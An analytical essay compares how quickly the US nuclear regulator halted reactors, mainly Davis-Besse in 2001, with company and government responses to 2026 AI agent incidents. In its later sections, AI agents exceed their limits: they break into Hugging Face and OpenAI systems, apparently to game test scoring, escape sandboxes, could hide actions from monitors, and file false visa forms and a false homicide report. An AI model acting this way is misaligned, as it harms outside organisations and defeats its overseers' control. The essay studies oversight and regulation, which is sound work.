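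The NRC tried milder measures first at Peach Bottom. It met with the company after the 1985 incident and fined it after the operators' errors. It issued the shutdown order only after an outside tip and a weekend of interviews left no doubt about the state of the control room.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has argued that the NRC later became more lenient. Its blog post *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 order with the mild treatment of sleeping staff at the same plant in 2007, and finds no apparent reason for the difference. One reason is that the staff asleep in 2007 were security guards, who do not run the reactor, so the NRC could more easily believe that replacing or retraining them would fix the problem while the plant kept running. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agency became more lenient.

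The number of orders doesn't show whether a regulator prevents trouble or fears the consequences of issuing an order, because it would issue none in either case. Prevention explains the cases where a licensee knows about a fault and agrees that it is serious, which is probably most of them. It does not explain the cases where the licensee disagrees and its reactor can still make money, which are the ones orders exist for. A more useful test is whether the staff have ever thought an order necessary and not issued it. In 2001 they drafted one for Davis-Besse, but the NRC let the reactor run.

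## Davis-Besse, 2001-2005: an order drafted and not issued

In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. They thought the reactor was probably leaking but could not check while it was running. FirstEnergy, the licensee, persuaded them to wait until February 2002. Less than three weeks after the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

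Two official inquiries reconstructed the decision. The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* followed in May 2004. GAO, then the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Cracks at other plants

The lid, or vessel head, was an 80-ton steel cap 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, most of them to guide the rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the cooling water underneath, which was at very high pressure, could force the nozzle out and escape through the hole.

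Between November 2000 and April 2001, licensees found cracked nozzles at four reactors, three of them at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. At two of the Oconee reactors, some cracks ran around the tube. These worried the NRC more than cracks along its length, which would normally cause a noticeable leak long before the tube broke. On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the licensees of all 69 reactors of the same general type. It asked the licensees of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Licensees have to answer a bulletin, but they do not have to do what it recommends.

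By 1 November, ten of the 12 reactors had been inspected or their operators had agreed to inspect them in time. The NRC gave D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan another 19 days because it had already been shut down for part of the year. At the remaining reactor, Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the refuelling planned for the end of March 2002. To support this, the company relied largely on its own checks of the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and sent photographs that NRC staff found too poor to justify an exception.

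The evidence against Davis-Besse was circumstantial but strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. Five of them had developed 16 leaking nozzles in about 15 years of combined operation, or roughly one per reactor per year. If leaks started independently at that rate, a reactor with no leaks in April 2000 had only about one chance in six of still having none by late November 2001. FirstEnergy's own estimates ranged from one leaking nozzle to nine.

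### An order and a telephone call

NRC staff were circulating draft orders by 30 October, according to a list of the agency's e-mails. On 16 November the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who had the authority to sign such an order, sent a draft to the Executive Director for Operations. He wrote in a memorandum that "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured" unless FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles. The order would have required the company to shut the reactor by 31 December and keep it shut until an inspection showed that the nozzles were sound. The NRC's lawyers raised no objection. The commissioners received the draft on 21 November, and the staff planned to wait at least five business days, until 29 November at the earliest, before issuing it.

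On about 27 November a senior manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him that the order had reached the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. The staff had a list of offers by that afternoon. FirstEnergy would bring the refuelling forward to 16 February, which it said was the earliest it could have new fuel. Until then it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow the cracking. It would also postpone maintenance that took safety systems out of service, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling.

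The next day Brian Sheron, an associate director, called together 12 to 16 staff and asked whether they could accept the February date. Three preferred to issue the order. Sheron then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until that date, and nobody did. The three later told the office's director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. The staff could not give the Inspector General any record of the discussion or a list of attendees.

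Sheron's second question was much easier to answer the way FirstEnergy wanted, because objecting required a belief that the reactor was dangerous. The draft order relied instead on the NRC's lack of assurance that the reactor was safe. An engineer who had no idea what an inspection would find could support the order and still have no reason to object when Sheron asked.

The NRC formally accepted FirstEnergy's offer on 4 December.

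| Date | Step | Days since the bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2001 | NRC bulletin on cracked nozzles | 0 |
| 16 November 2001 | staff complete a draft shutdown order | 105 |
| 28 November 2001 | staff meeting accepts the February date | 117 |
| 31 December 2001 | shutdown date in the draft order | 150 |
| 16 February 2002 | reactor shuts down | 197 |
| 7 March 2002 | FirstEnergy finds the cavity | 216 |
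| March 2002, days later | confirmatory action letter | about 220 |
| May 2003 | final Red finding | 636 to 666 |
| March 2004 | NRC allows a restart | 941 to 971 |
| April 2005 | civil penalty of $5.45 million | 1,337 to 1,366 |

### What the acid had done

The inspection found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine went through the nozzle wall. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was little more than an inch long and did not go through the wall, so the accident the staff had feared was not close.

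While repairing the nozzles, workers found a cavity next to one of them, about 5 inches long, up to 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep. The carbon steel there was completely gone, and only the stainless steel lining on the inner surface, which was not designed to hold pressure, still held in the reactor's water. Reports of the lining's thickness range from three-sixteenths of an inch in GAO's description of the vessel, to a quarter of an inch in Nuclear Engineering International, to about three-eighths in the Inspector General's report. Even by the thickest estimate, about 94% of the metal at that spot was gone. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

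The acid came from the cooling water, in which operators of this type of reactor dissolve boric acid to help control the reaction. Stainless steel resists the acid, but carbon steel does not. GAO's three consultants, all professors of nuclear engineering, explained that leaking water can leave a wet and highly corrosive layer beneath a dry crust, because as some of the water evaporates, the acid in the rest becomes more concentrated and slows further evaporation. The NRC's staff had instead expected any water that leaked out at around 600°F to flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals.

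A very small leak caused the corrosion. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. The licence allowed 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources. An NRC team that began work on 12 March concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water through the hole, and if the emergency cooling had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted. In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the head would have lasted another two to 13 months after 16 February 2002. FirstEnergy had originally planned to run the reactor until the end of March, about two weeks before the earliest date in that range. The estimate was very uncertain. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a spare head with a similar cavity, the lining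 burst once at 2,700 pounds per square inch and once at 2,000, which was below Davis-Besse's operating pressure of 2,185. The emergency cooling might also have failed. According to the campaign group Public Citizen, the NRC gave it a preliminary Yellow finding in July 2003 because defects might have stopped it working properly.

### Why the order stayed in draft

Several officials believed they needed proof of a leak. The technical specifications allowed no leakage through the metal that holds in the reactor's cooling water, and required the operators to shut down within 36 hours if they found any. GAO called the situation a Catch-22 because the NRC wanted irrefutable proof before it would order a shutdown, but could get that proof only by inspecting the reactor while it was shut down.

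The draft order avoided this difficulty by alleging only a "potentially hazardous condition", not a leak. That is the kind of ground allowed under the NRC's rule on orders. Yet the director whose office had drafted the order told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis. The commissioners replied that no senior staff member remembered him raising such doubts.

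The staff had set the inspection deadline at 31 December to give licensees five months to find scarce inspectors and equipment. The commissioners' assistants asked why Davis-Besse would be safe on that day and unsafe on the next. The staff had no good answer, but cracks grow gradually, so the same question could be asked of any date and could have delayed the inspection indefinitely. A more useful question would have been how long the NRC should let a reactor run when it had good reason to suspect a leak. GAO's consultants thought the arbitrary date had in effect moved the burden of proof from FirstEnergy to the agency.

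The NRC's risk estimate should have helped the case for the order. The staff put the frequency of an accident caused by an ejected nozzle at 0.02 a year and, using a figure from FirstEnergy, the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 0.0027. Multiplying them gives:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500

An added risk of 0.000054 a year comes to about 7 in a million over the 47 days between the two shutdown dates, which the NRC gave as 5 in a million. The agency's guidance generally ruled out licence changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the annual estimate was more than five times that. The limit for temporary relaxations of a technical specification was 5 in ten million, a tenth of the NRC's rounded figure for the 47 days.

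NRC officials answered that the risk was temporary and that they had tolerated much higher risks at other plants. They also argued that the yearly figure should be averaged over the whole year, counting the risk in the other 45 weeks as zero. GAO's consultants found that this conflicted with the guidance. As with a finding's colour, such averaging makes almost any danger look acceptable if the delay is short enough. On the colour scale, 7 in a million would be White.

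The estimate was also too low. It left out corrosion, and nobody had worked out how uncertain it was. FirstEnergy's analysis excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the head as not susceptible to cracks around the tube, and three of them turned out to have cracks through the wall. It is hard to know how much the estimate affected the decision. Some officials told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of it, and another said he had ignored it.

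FirstEnergy's other assurances were weak. One NRC official called the proposed measures "window dressing", because lowering the reactor's temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly affect the cracks. The staff did give weight to FirstEnergy's promise to assign an operator to emergency cooling, because they thought he would have no other duties. After accepting the deal, they learned that FirstEnergy had meant to add the task to someone's normal work.

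Cost was the remaining consideration. FirstEnergy told the NRC that shutting down so soon before a planned shutdown would be expensive, could affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, and would expose inspectors to more radiation. Inspection equipment was also scarce, and one NRC engineer thought that only two suitable sets existed in the country. A senior manager wrote in an e-mail that it would "clearly be punitive" to shut a plant immediately and leave it idle for a month waiting for the equipment. The shortage was a fair reason to delay the inspection but a weaker reason to keep the reactor running in the meantime, since an idle reactor could not have ejected a nozzle at full pressure.

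### The Inspector General and the commissioners

The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the decision was driven "in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high standard, requiring absolute proof before it would shut a plant.

Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied nine days later for all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) accepted part of one finding, that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's measures better. He called the other four findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the bulletin had always allowed a licensee to justify a later date, that the staff had prepared the order only in case they needed it, and that an order did not require absolute proof. He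 also wrote that the staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. He described criticising them because of corrosion that nobody knew about as "Monday-morning quarterbacking", or judging with hindsight.

Meserve was right that the order had always been conditional, though the staff's covering memorandum had described a stricter condition. There the staff expected the order to become unnecessary if FirstEnergy committed to shutting down by 31 December, but FirstEnergy never made that commitment. Meserve's point about unanimity is weaker because it applies only to Sheron's second question.

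The argument from hindsight is partly fair, because the staff forecast the cracks well. But they wanted the inspection because they did not know the condition of the head, so an accurate forecast of one kind of damage was not enough to justify delaying it. Corrosion was also a known possibility. In 1994 an internal NRC memo had concluded that water leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the head, although the agency thought this would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

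GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion about money, because the staff had not written down why they accepted the offer. In December 2001 they had promised FirstEnergy a written assessment, but they did not send it until a year later, after the discovery of the cavity. GAO objected strongly to how the staff had reached the decision, though not necessarily to the decision itself, given what they knew. The staff had used guidance meant for licence amendments because the NRC had none on when to shut down a plant. GAO recommended that the NRC write some, but the NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and its most senior managers could decide the rest.

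### What the inspectors on site had seen

The NRC had two resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, where there had been signs of a leak for years. Until mid-1998 the reactor lost no more than about 0.06 gallons a minute from unidentified sources. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8. In 1999 FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve that accounted for most of the increase, but afterwards the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. This was still far below the limit of 1 gallon a minute, so the NRC did not pursue the remaining increase.

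Boric acid was also settling all over the containment building, which surrounds the reactor. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Radiation monitor filters that normally needed changing once a month clogged hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters began to collect dark particles of iron oxide, or rust, which meant carbon steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors described the problem in their reports that year as a distraction to plant staff. FirstEnergy later said it had recognised the individual problems but seen "no collective significance" in them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

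The clearest evidence was a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head, taken during the April 2000 refuelling. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown it to one of the resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember seeing it but did not dispute the account, and said he would not have thought it important at the time. He assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy falsely recorded that it had done so.

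The resident inspectors told the regional office about conditions at the plant, but it sent no extra inspectors. The branch chief responsible for the staff overseeing the head inspection in 2000 said he had not known about the acid. The regional inspector who watched that work did not know about the NRC's notices on boric acid corrosion. Specialists at headquarters might have understood the signs of corrosion, but the regional office passed on only what it considered important to safety.

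Several things made the connection harder to make. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so managers spent little time on the plant at review meetings. The regional office was busy with worse plants and left a senior post covering Davis-Besse empty for most of two years. In 1999 the NRC closed the office that analysed operating experience from different reactors. When the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000, the agency stopped recording minor issues, and the leaks disappeared from its inspection reports. All of Davis-Besse's grades under the new system were Green until the discovery.

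Headquarters did not ask either. In November 2001, while officials were debating whether Davis-Besse had a leak, the people who had watched the filters clog were at the plant every day. Jack Strosnider, an NRC official involved in the decision, told GAO's consultants that he did not believe anyone had contacted the resident inspector, and that a resident could rarely offer substantive help with such a question. The consultants found no sign that headquarters and the resident had communicated. A call might not have changed the outcome, because the resident did not suspect the reactor vessel head. But a specialist who heard about rust in the filters might well have asked where it was coming from.

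The staff eventually accepted much of this criticism. In their reply to the Inspector General's second inquiry, they conceded "an institutional failure" during the April 2000 refuelling, according to his note on the reply (Bell, 2004, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*).

### Four delays

| From | To | Days | The reactor meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspicion, 3 August 2001 | shutdown, 16 February 2002 | 197 | running |
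| discovery, 7 March 2002 | confirmatory action letter, March 2002 | about a week | off |
| discovery, 7 March 2002 | final Red finding, May 2003 | 420 to 450 | off |
| discovery, 7 March 2002 | civil penalty, April 2005 | 1,121 to 1,150 | off until March 2004, then running |

Only the 197-day delay left the public exposed to the danger. The NRC's compromise added 47 of those days, and the other 150 came from the deadline it had set in August for reasons of scheduling. Even if the staff had issued their order, Davis-Besse would have run for almost five months after the bulletin. The halt took about 22 months counting from the photographs of April 2000, and 92 days counting from 16 November, when the director wrote that he could not be sure of adequate protection. At Peach Bottom the NRC issued its order within a week, but it had witnesses there.

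The NRC took only about a week to issue the letter because the reactor was already off and FirstEnergy could not argue that the head was sound. As at San Onofre, the company then needed the NRC's approval to restart. The NRC also put the plant under special oversight, as it later did with Fort Calhoun.

The Red finding followed the same pattern as the slow cases at V. C. Summer and Arkansas Nuclear One. The staff took about 11 months to reach a preliminary colour, in February 2003, and about three more to make it final. Under today's 255-day goal, it would have been due on 17 November 2002. During the wait, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group opposed to nuclear power, complained that after more than nine months, by its count, the NRC still had no colour for the worst damage of its kind. It asked why the public should trust the NRC's grades. The complaint was reasonable,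 but an earlier colour would not have made anyone safer while the reactor was off.

The penalty took longest because it also depended on whether anyone had deliberately misled the agency. NRC (2003) explained that enforcement would take account of an investigation into possible wilful violations and the accuracy of the information FirstEnergy had supplied. *David Geisen's Motion to Compel the Production*, filed by the former employee whom the NRC later barred from nuclear work, gives the date of the investigators' report as 22 August 2003, which was day 533. The penalty came at least 19 months after that, and a separate Justice Department inquiry may explain part of the delay.

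By then Davis-Besse had been running again for about a year. FirstEnergy had fitted a new vessel head, replaced the plant's managers and spent some time convincing the NRC that its staff would put safety first. In November 2003, 17% of the workers FirstEnergy surveyed still thought management cared more about cost and schedule than safety. The penalty was less than 1% of the roughly $640 million that the shutdown and restart work cost the company.

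## The AI agent incidents of 2026: how quickly companies and governments acted

While NRC officials debated whether to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor, they apparently never spoke to the resident inspector who had watched its filters clog. OpenAI had a similar communication failure in 2026. One team saw the company's AI agents misbehave in May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what that team had seen. Within a week, the agents had broken into another company's servers.

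An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. Several times in 2026, agents from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got into outside systems while the companies were training or testing them. The NRC starts its 255-day count when someone identifies a fault. For these incidents it makes more sense to count from the event, because the companies sometimes took months to notice what their agents had done.

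### Eight days to notice an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

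| Date | Step | Days from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | an agent leaves the first message for other agents | 60 before |
| 26 May | an agent first reaches the internet | 46 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 6 before |
| 8 July | agents regain internet access and resume messaging | 3 before |
| 11 July | agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 13 July | last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered | 2 |
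| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert and begins stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 46 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 48 |

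Most of the earlier dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which the company concedes that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded a server that supplied them with software, and the security team rebuilt it. Rebuilding the server erased the messages, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and the agents were in contact again on the day the company finished the rebuild.

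Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, and reports that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so probably no earlier than Monday 13 July. The agents had been inside its systems over the weekend. The remedies Hugging Face listed include alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been poor.

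The company published its notice no more than three days after that Monday, while still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. It had also told law enforcement agencies, so they knew of the attack by day 5, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI might have connected the attack to its own agents sooner. Hugging Face's notice described a swarm of autonomous agents, apparently built on a tool for security research, which was close to what OpenAI had been running. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, apparently to ask whether OpenAI was also a victim. Three days later, an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack.

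### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could end the test runs. OpenAI began to do so on 19 July, six days after the last agent action that Hugging Face recovered. In those six days the agents got into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

It is less clear why the attack on Hugging Face ended when it did. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's staff and their own AI tools with detecting and stopping the activity there. METR dates the attack's decline to 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, but does not know why. Two large batches that had started at different times stopped at about the same moment, which suggests a common cause on OpenAI's side. This cannot have been a response to the attack, which OpenAI had not yet noticed. Containment on Hugging Face's systems took about two days, but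 the attack may have been ending anyway.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which uses software to read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, though OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the attack. A version of the system already existed at the time, and OpenAI used it on many of its training runs but not on these tests.

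An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. In May, staff saw the behaviour themselves, but the tests continued. OpenAI's new rules are meant to address this by requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut agents down automatically.

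The 30-minute rule resembles a reactor's technical specifications because it sets the time limit in advance and requires a stop by default. But the NRC can enforce the specifications, while OpenAI wrote its own rule and can change it.

### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research began work at OpenAI on 29 July, 18 days after the attack started and eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Their staff spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data in their early reports, and eventually shared more than a thousand records of what individual agents had done.

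The investigators' work supports the dates of the attack but not OpenAI's account of how it noticed. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's network and the alert of 19 July. The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The only evidence for the eight-day delay is OpenAI's own statements. They are unflattering, and a company trying to look good would probably have left out the late-May sighting, so there is no obvious reason to doubt them.

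OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyse the records. They admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their findings.

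### Two pauses

By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated the experimental model that drove most of the attack and locked researchers out of it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also slowed work on other models. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If the pause had ended by the time of the announcement, it began by 4 August, at most 16 days after the alert.

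During the pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller runs and tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and it attacked during a test, so the pause covered neither the model nor the testing. OpenAI had already dealt with both directly. It used the pause to strengthen its research systems before training more capable models, including one called Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities.

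The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI restarted it two days later, 40 days after the alert. METR and Redwood had published their report in the meantime but had no part in the decision to restart.

The second pause came sooner after the event and was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training its most capable models, apparently on the same day. It also stopped running them internally, at least for tasks in which they could use tools.

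During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit.

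The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

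Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart Peach Bottom and waited more than two years. OpenAI appears to have needed nobody's permission to resume, and both its pauses were short. That probably made them easier to start, because a manager has much less to fear from acting on thin evidence when the decision can be reversed in two weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped its most capable models over an escape that it described as limited. The weakness is that OpenAI also decided when the danger was over, while new products and a great deal of money depended on its decision.

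### Incidents that took months to notice

Hugging Face's own security team found the attack. Delays were much longer when the affected organisation noticed nothing.

On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company had begun a broad review of its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, which is presumably how it found the June incident. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. Most of those organisations may have suffered little or no harm, but many probably learned of the activity long after it happened.

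OpenAI already knew for between 10 and 40 days of the Medicare delay. Investigators need some time to establish what an agent did, and a false alarm to a government would have been embarrassing, but Hugging Face had shown in July that a company can give notice before it has all the answers.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest incident three to four months after it happened.

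In another case, agents that Anthropic was testing filled in visa applications on the US State Department's public website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. An agent also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. Anthropic found these incidents only in late September, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish broadcaster's account of reporting by Axios. The last visa application was at least three weeks old by then, so it was too late to stop any of them.

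The table counts days from the first known event in each case. It gives a range where only the month is known, and it treats late September as September 21 to 30.

| Incident | Company noticed | Activity stopped | Outsiders told | Next government step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 | 2 at Hugging Face, 8 or more at OpenAI | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI | 49, EU requests for information |
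| OpenAI, Medicare portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 | no clear date | 84, to the government | 110, parliamentary hearing |
| Anthropic, three organisations, from April | by 30 July | no clear date | 91 to 120 | 121 to 150, EU requests for information |
| Anthropic, visa forms, from May | 113 to 152 | in August, unnoticed | by 10 October | by 10 October, White House statement |
| OpenAI, internet access, 20 September | same day, apparently | same day, apparently | within a week | 24, US subpoenas |

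OpenAI noticed the September incident within a day, compared with eight days for the July incident. The company had required monitoring of such training runs since August, which may explain the difference, but one case cannot show that the monitoring works in general. Companies also know only about the incidents they find, so the visa applications would not appear in any table if Anthropic had not looked through its logs in September.

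### What governments did

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have ordered either company to stop a model, a test or a training run. Governments asked questions, and some in the United States went to court.

The Australian parliament held a hearing on the Medicare case on 6 October, 26 days after OpenAI notified the government. Two days earlier, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first public action concerned Anthropic's visa applications. By 10 October the task force had said that notifying the victims of such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". The statement set no penalty for a company that reported late or did nothing.

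Clayton later described how the government had used its influence, saying in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and make sure it did not happen again. Anthropic said that the activity had already stopped. The task force is considering mandatory incident reports, but its job is to make recommendations to the president within 120 days. If the count began on 4 October, they are due on 1 February 2027.

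The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation over the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, 95 days after the Hugging Face attack began. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing material, and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in the same week. Both proceedings may eventually change how the companies behave, but neither was designed to interrupt a test that is going wrong.

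The European Union had the most relevant law, the AI Act, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August, 22 days after the attack. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in an interview published in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received them.

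The AI Office asked detailed questions about the incidents themselves only on 6 November, 118 days after the attack on Hugging Face. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explains that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed the incident reports that the law requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which fits the dates in the table.

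Like the NRC's 2001 bulletin on cracked nozzles, these requests require a company to answer but not to stop anything. The Act also lets the Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. That power would have helped little in July, because most of the agents' activity came from a model that was never on the market.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The rules would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is sensible if the aim is to hold companies responsible for damage. It would not help the AI Office stop a dangerous test, because its authority would begin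 only after an agent had escaped.

The EU's AI Office had not opened formal proceedings by the start of December. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the office could open cases against both companies that month or in January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Even if the cases had opened immediately, almost five months would have passed since the attack, and OpenAI had already paused and resumed its training twice.

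## What the NRC's delays would mean for halting an AI deployment

Five months would be quick for a serious NRC finding, but the agency has stopped a reactor within days. The table counts days from the event in the second column. A dash means the stage did not happen or played no part in stopping the reactor.

| Case | Count starts | Reactor off | Order or confirmatory letter | Final colour | Penalty |
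|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | tip about sleeping operators | 9 at the latest | 7 | — | 496 to 526, proposed |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | bulletin on cracked nozzles | 197 | about 220 | 636 to 666 | 1,337 to 1,366 |
| Browns Ferry, 2010 | operators find the valve blocked | already off | 1,013 to 1,043 | 198 | — |
| San Onofre, 2012 | steam generator leak | 0 | 56 | — | — |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 | stator accident | 0 | 1,158 to 1,187 | 449 | — |
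| Davis-Besse, 2021 | generator fails a test | — | — | 278 | — |
| V. C. Summer, 2022 | fuel pipe leaks | — | — | 414 | — |

None of these reactors shut down because of the colour the NRC gave a finding. At San Onofre and Arkansas Nuclear One, the operators or the automatic protection shut the reactor down before the NRC had anything to decide. The NRC wanted a running reactor off while the licensee wanted it on in only two cases, and the delays, 9 days and 197 days, are too far apart to average.

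With so few cases, the length of each stage can only be a rough range.

| Stage | Low | Typical | High | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins, someone notices | same day | about five months | four years or more | 5 |
| Operators know of the fault, licence limit expires | 36 hours | too few cases | 8.5 days | 2 licence clauses |
| NRC suspects danger, unwilling licensee stops | 9 days | too few cases | 197 days | 2 |
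| Reactor already off, letter keeps it off | about a week | too few cases | 56 days | 2 |
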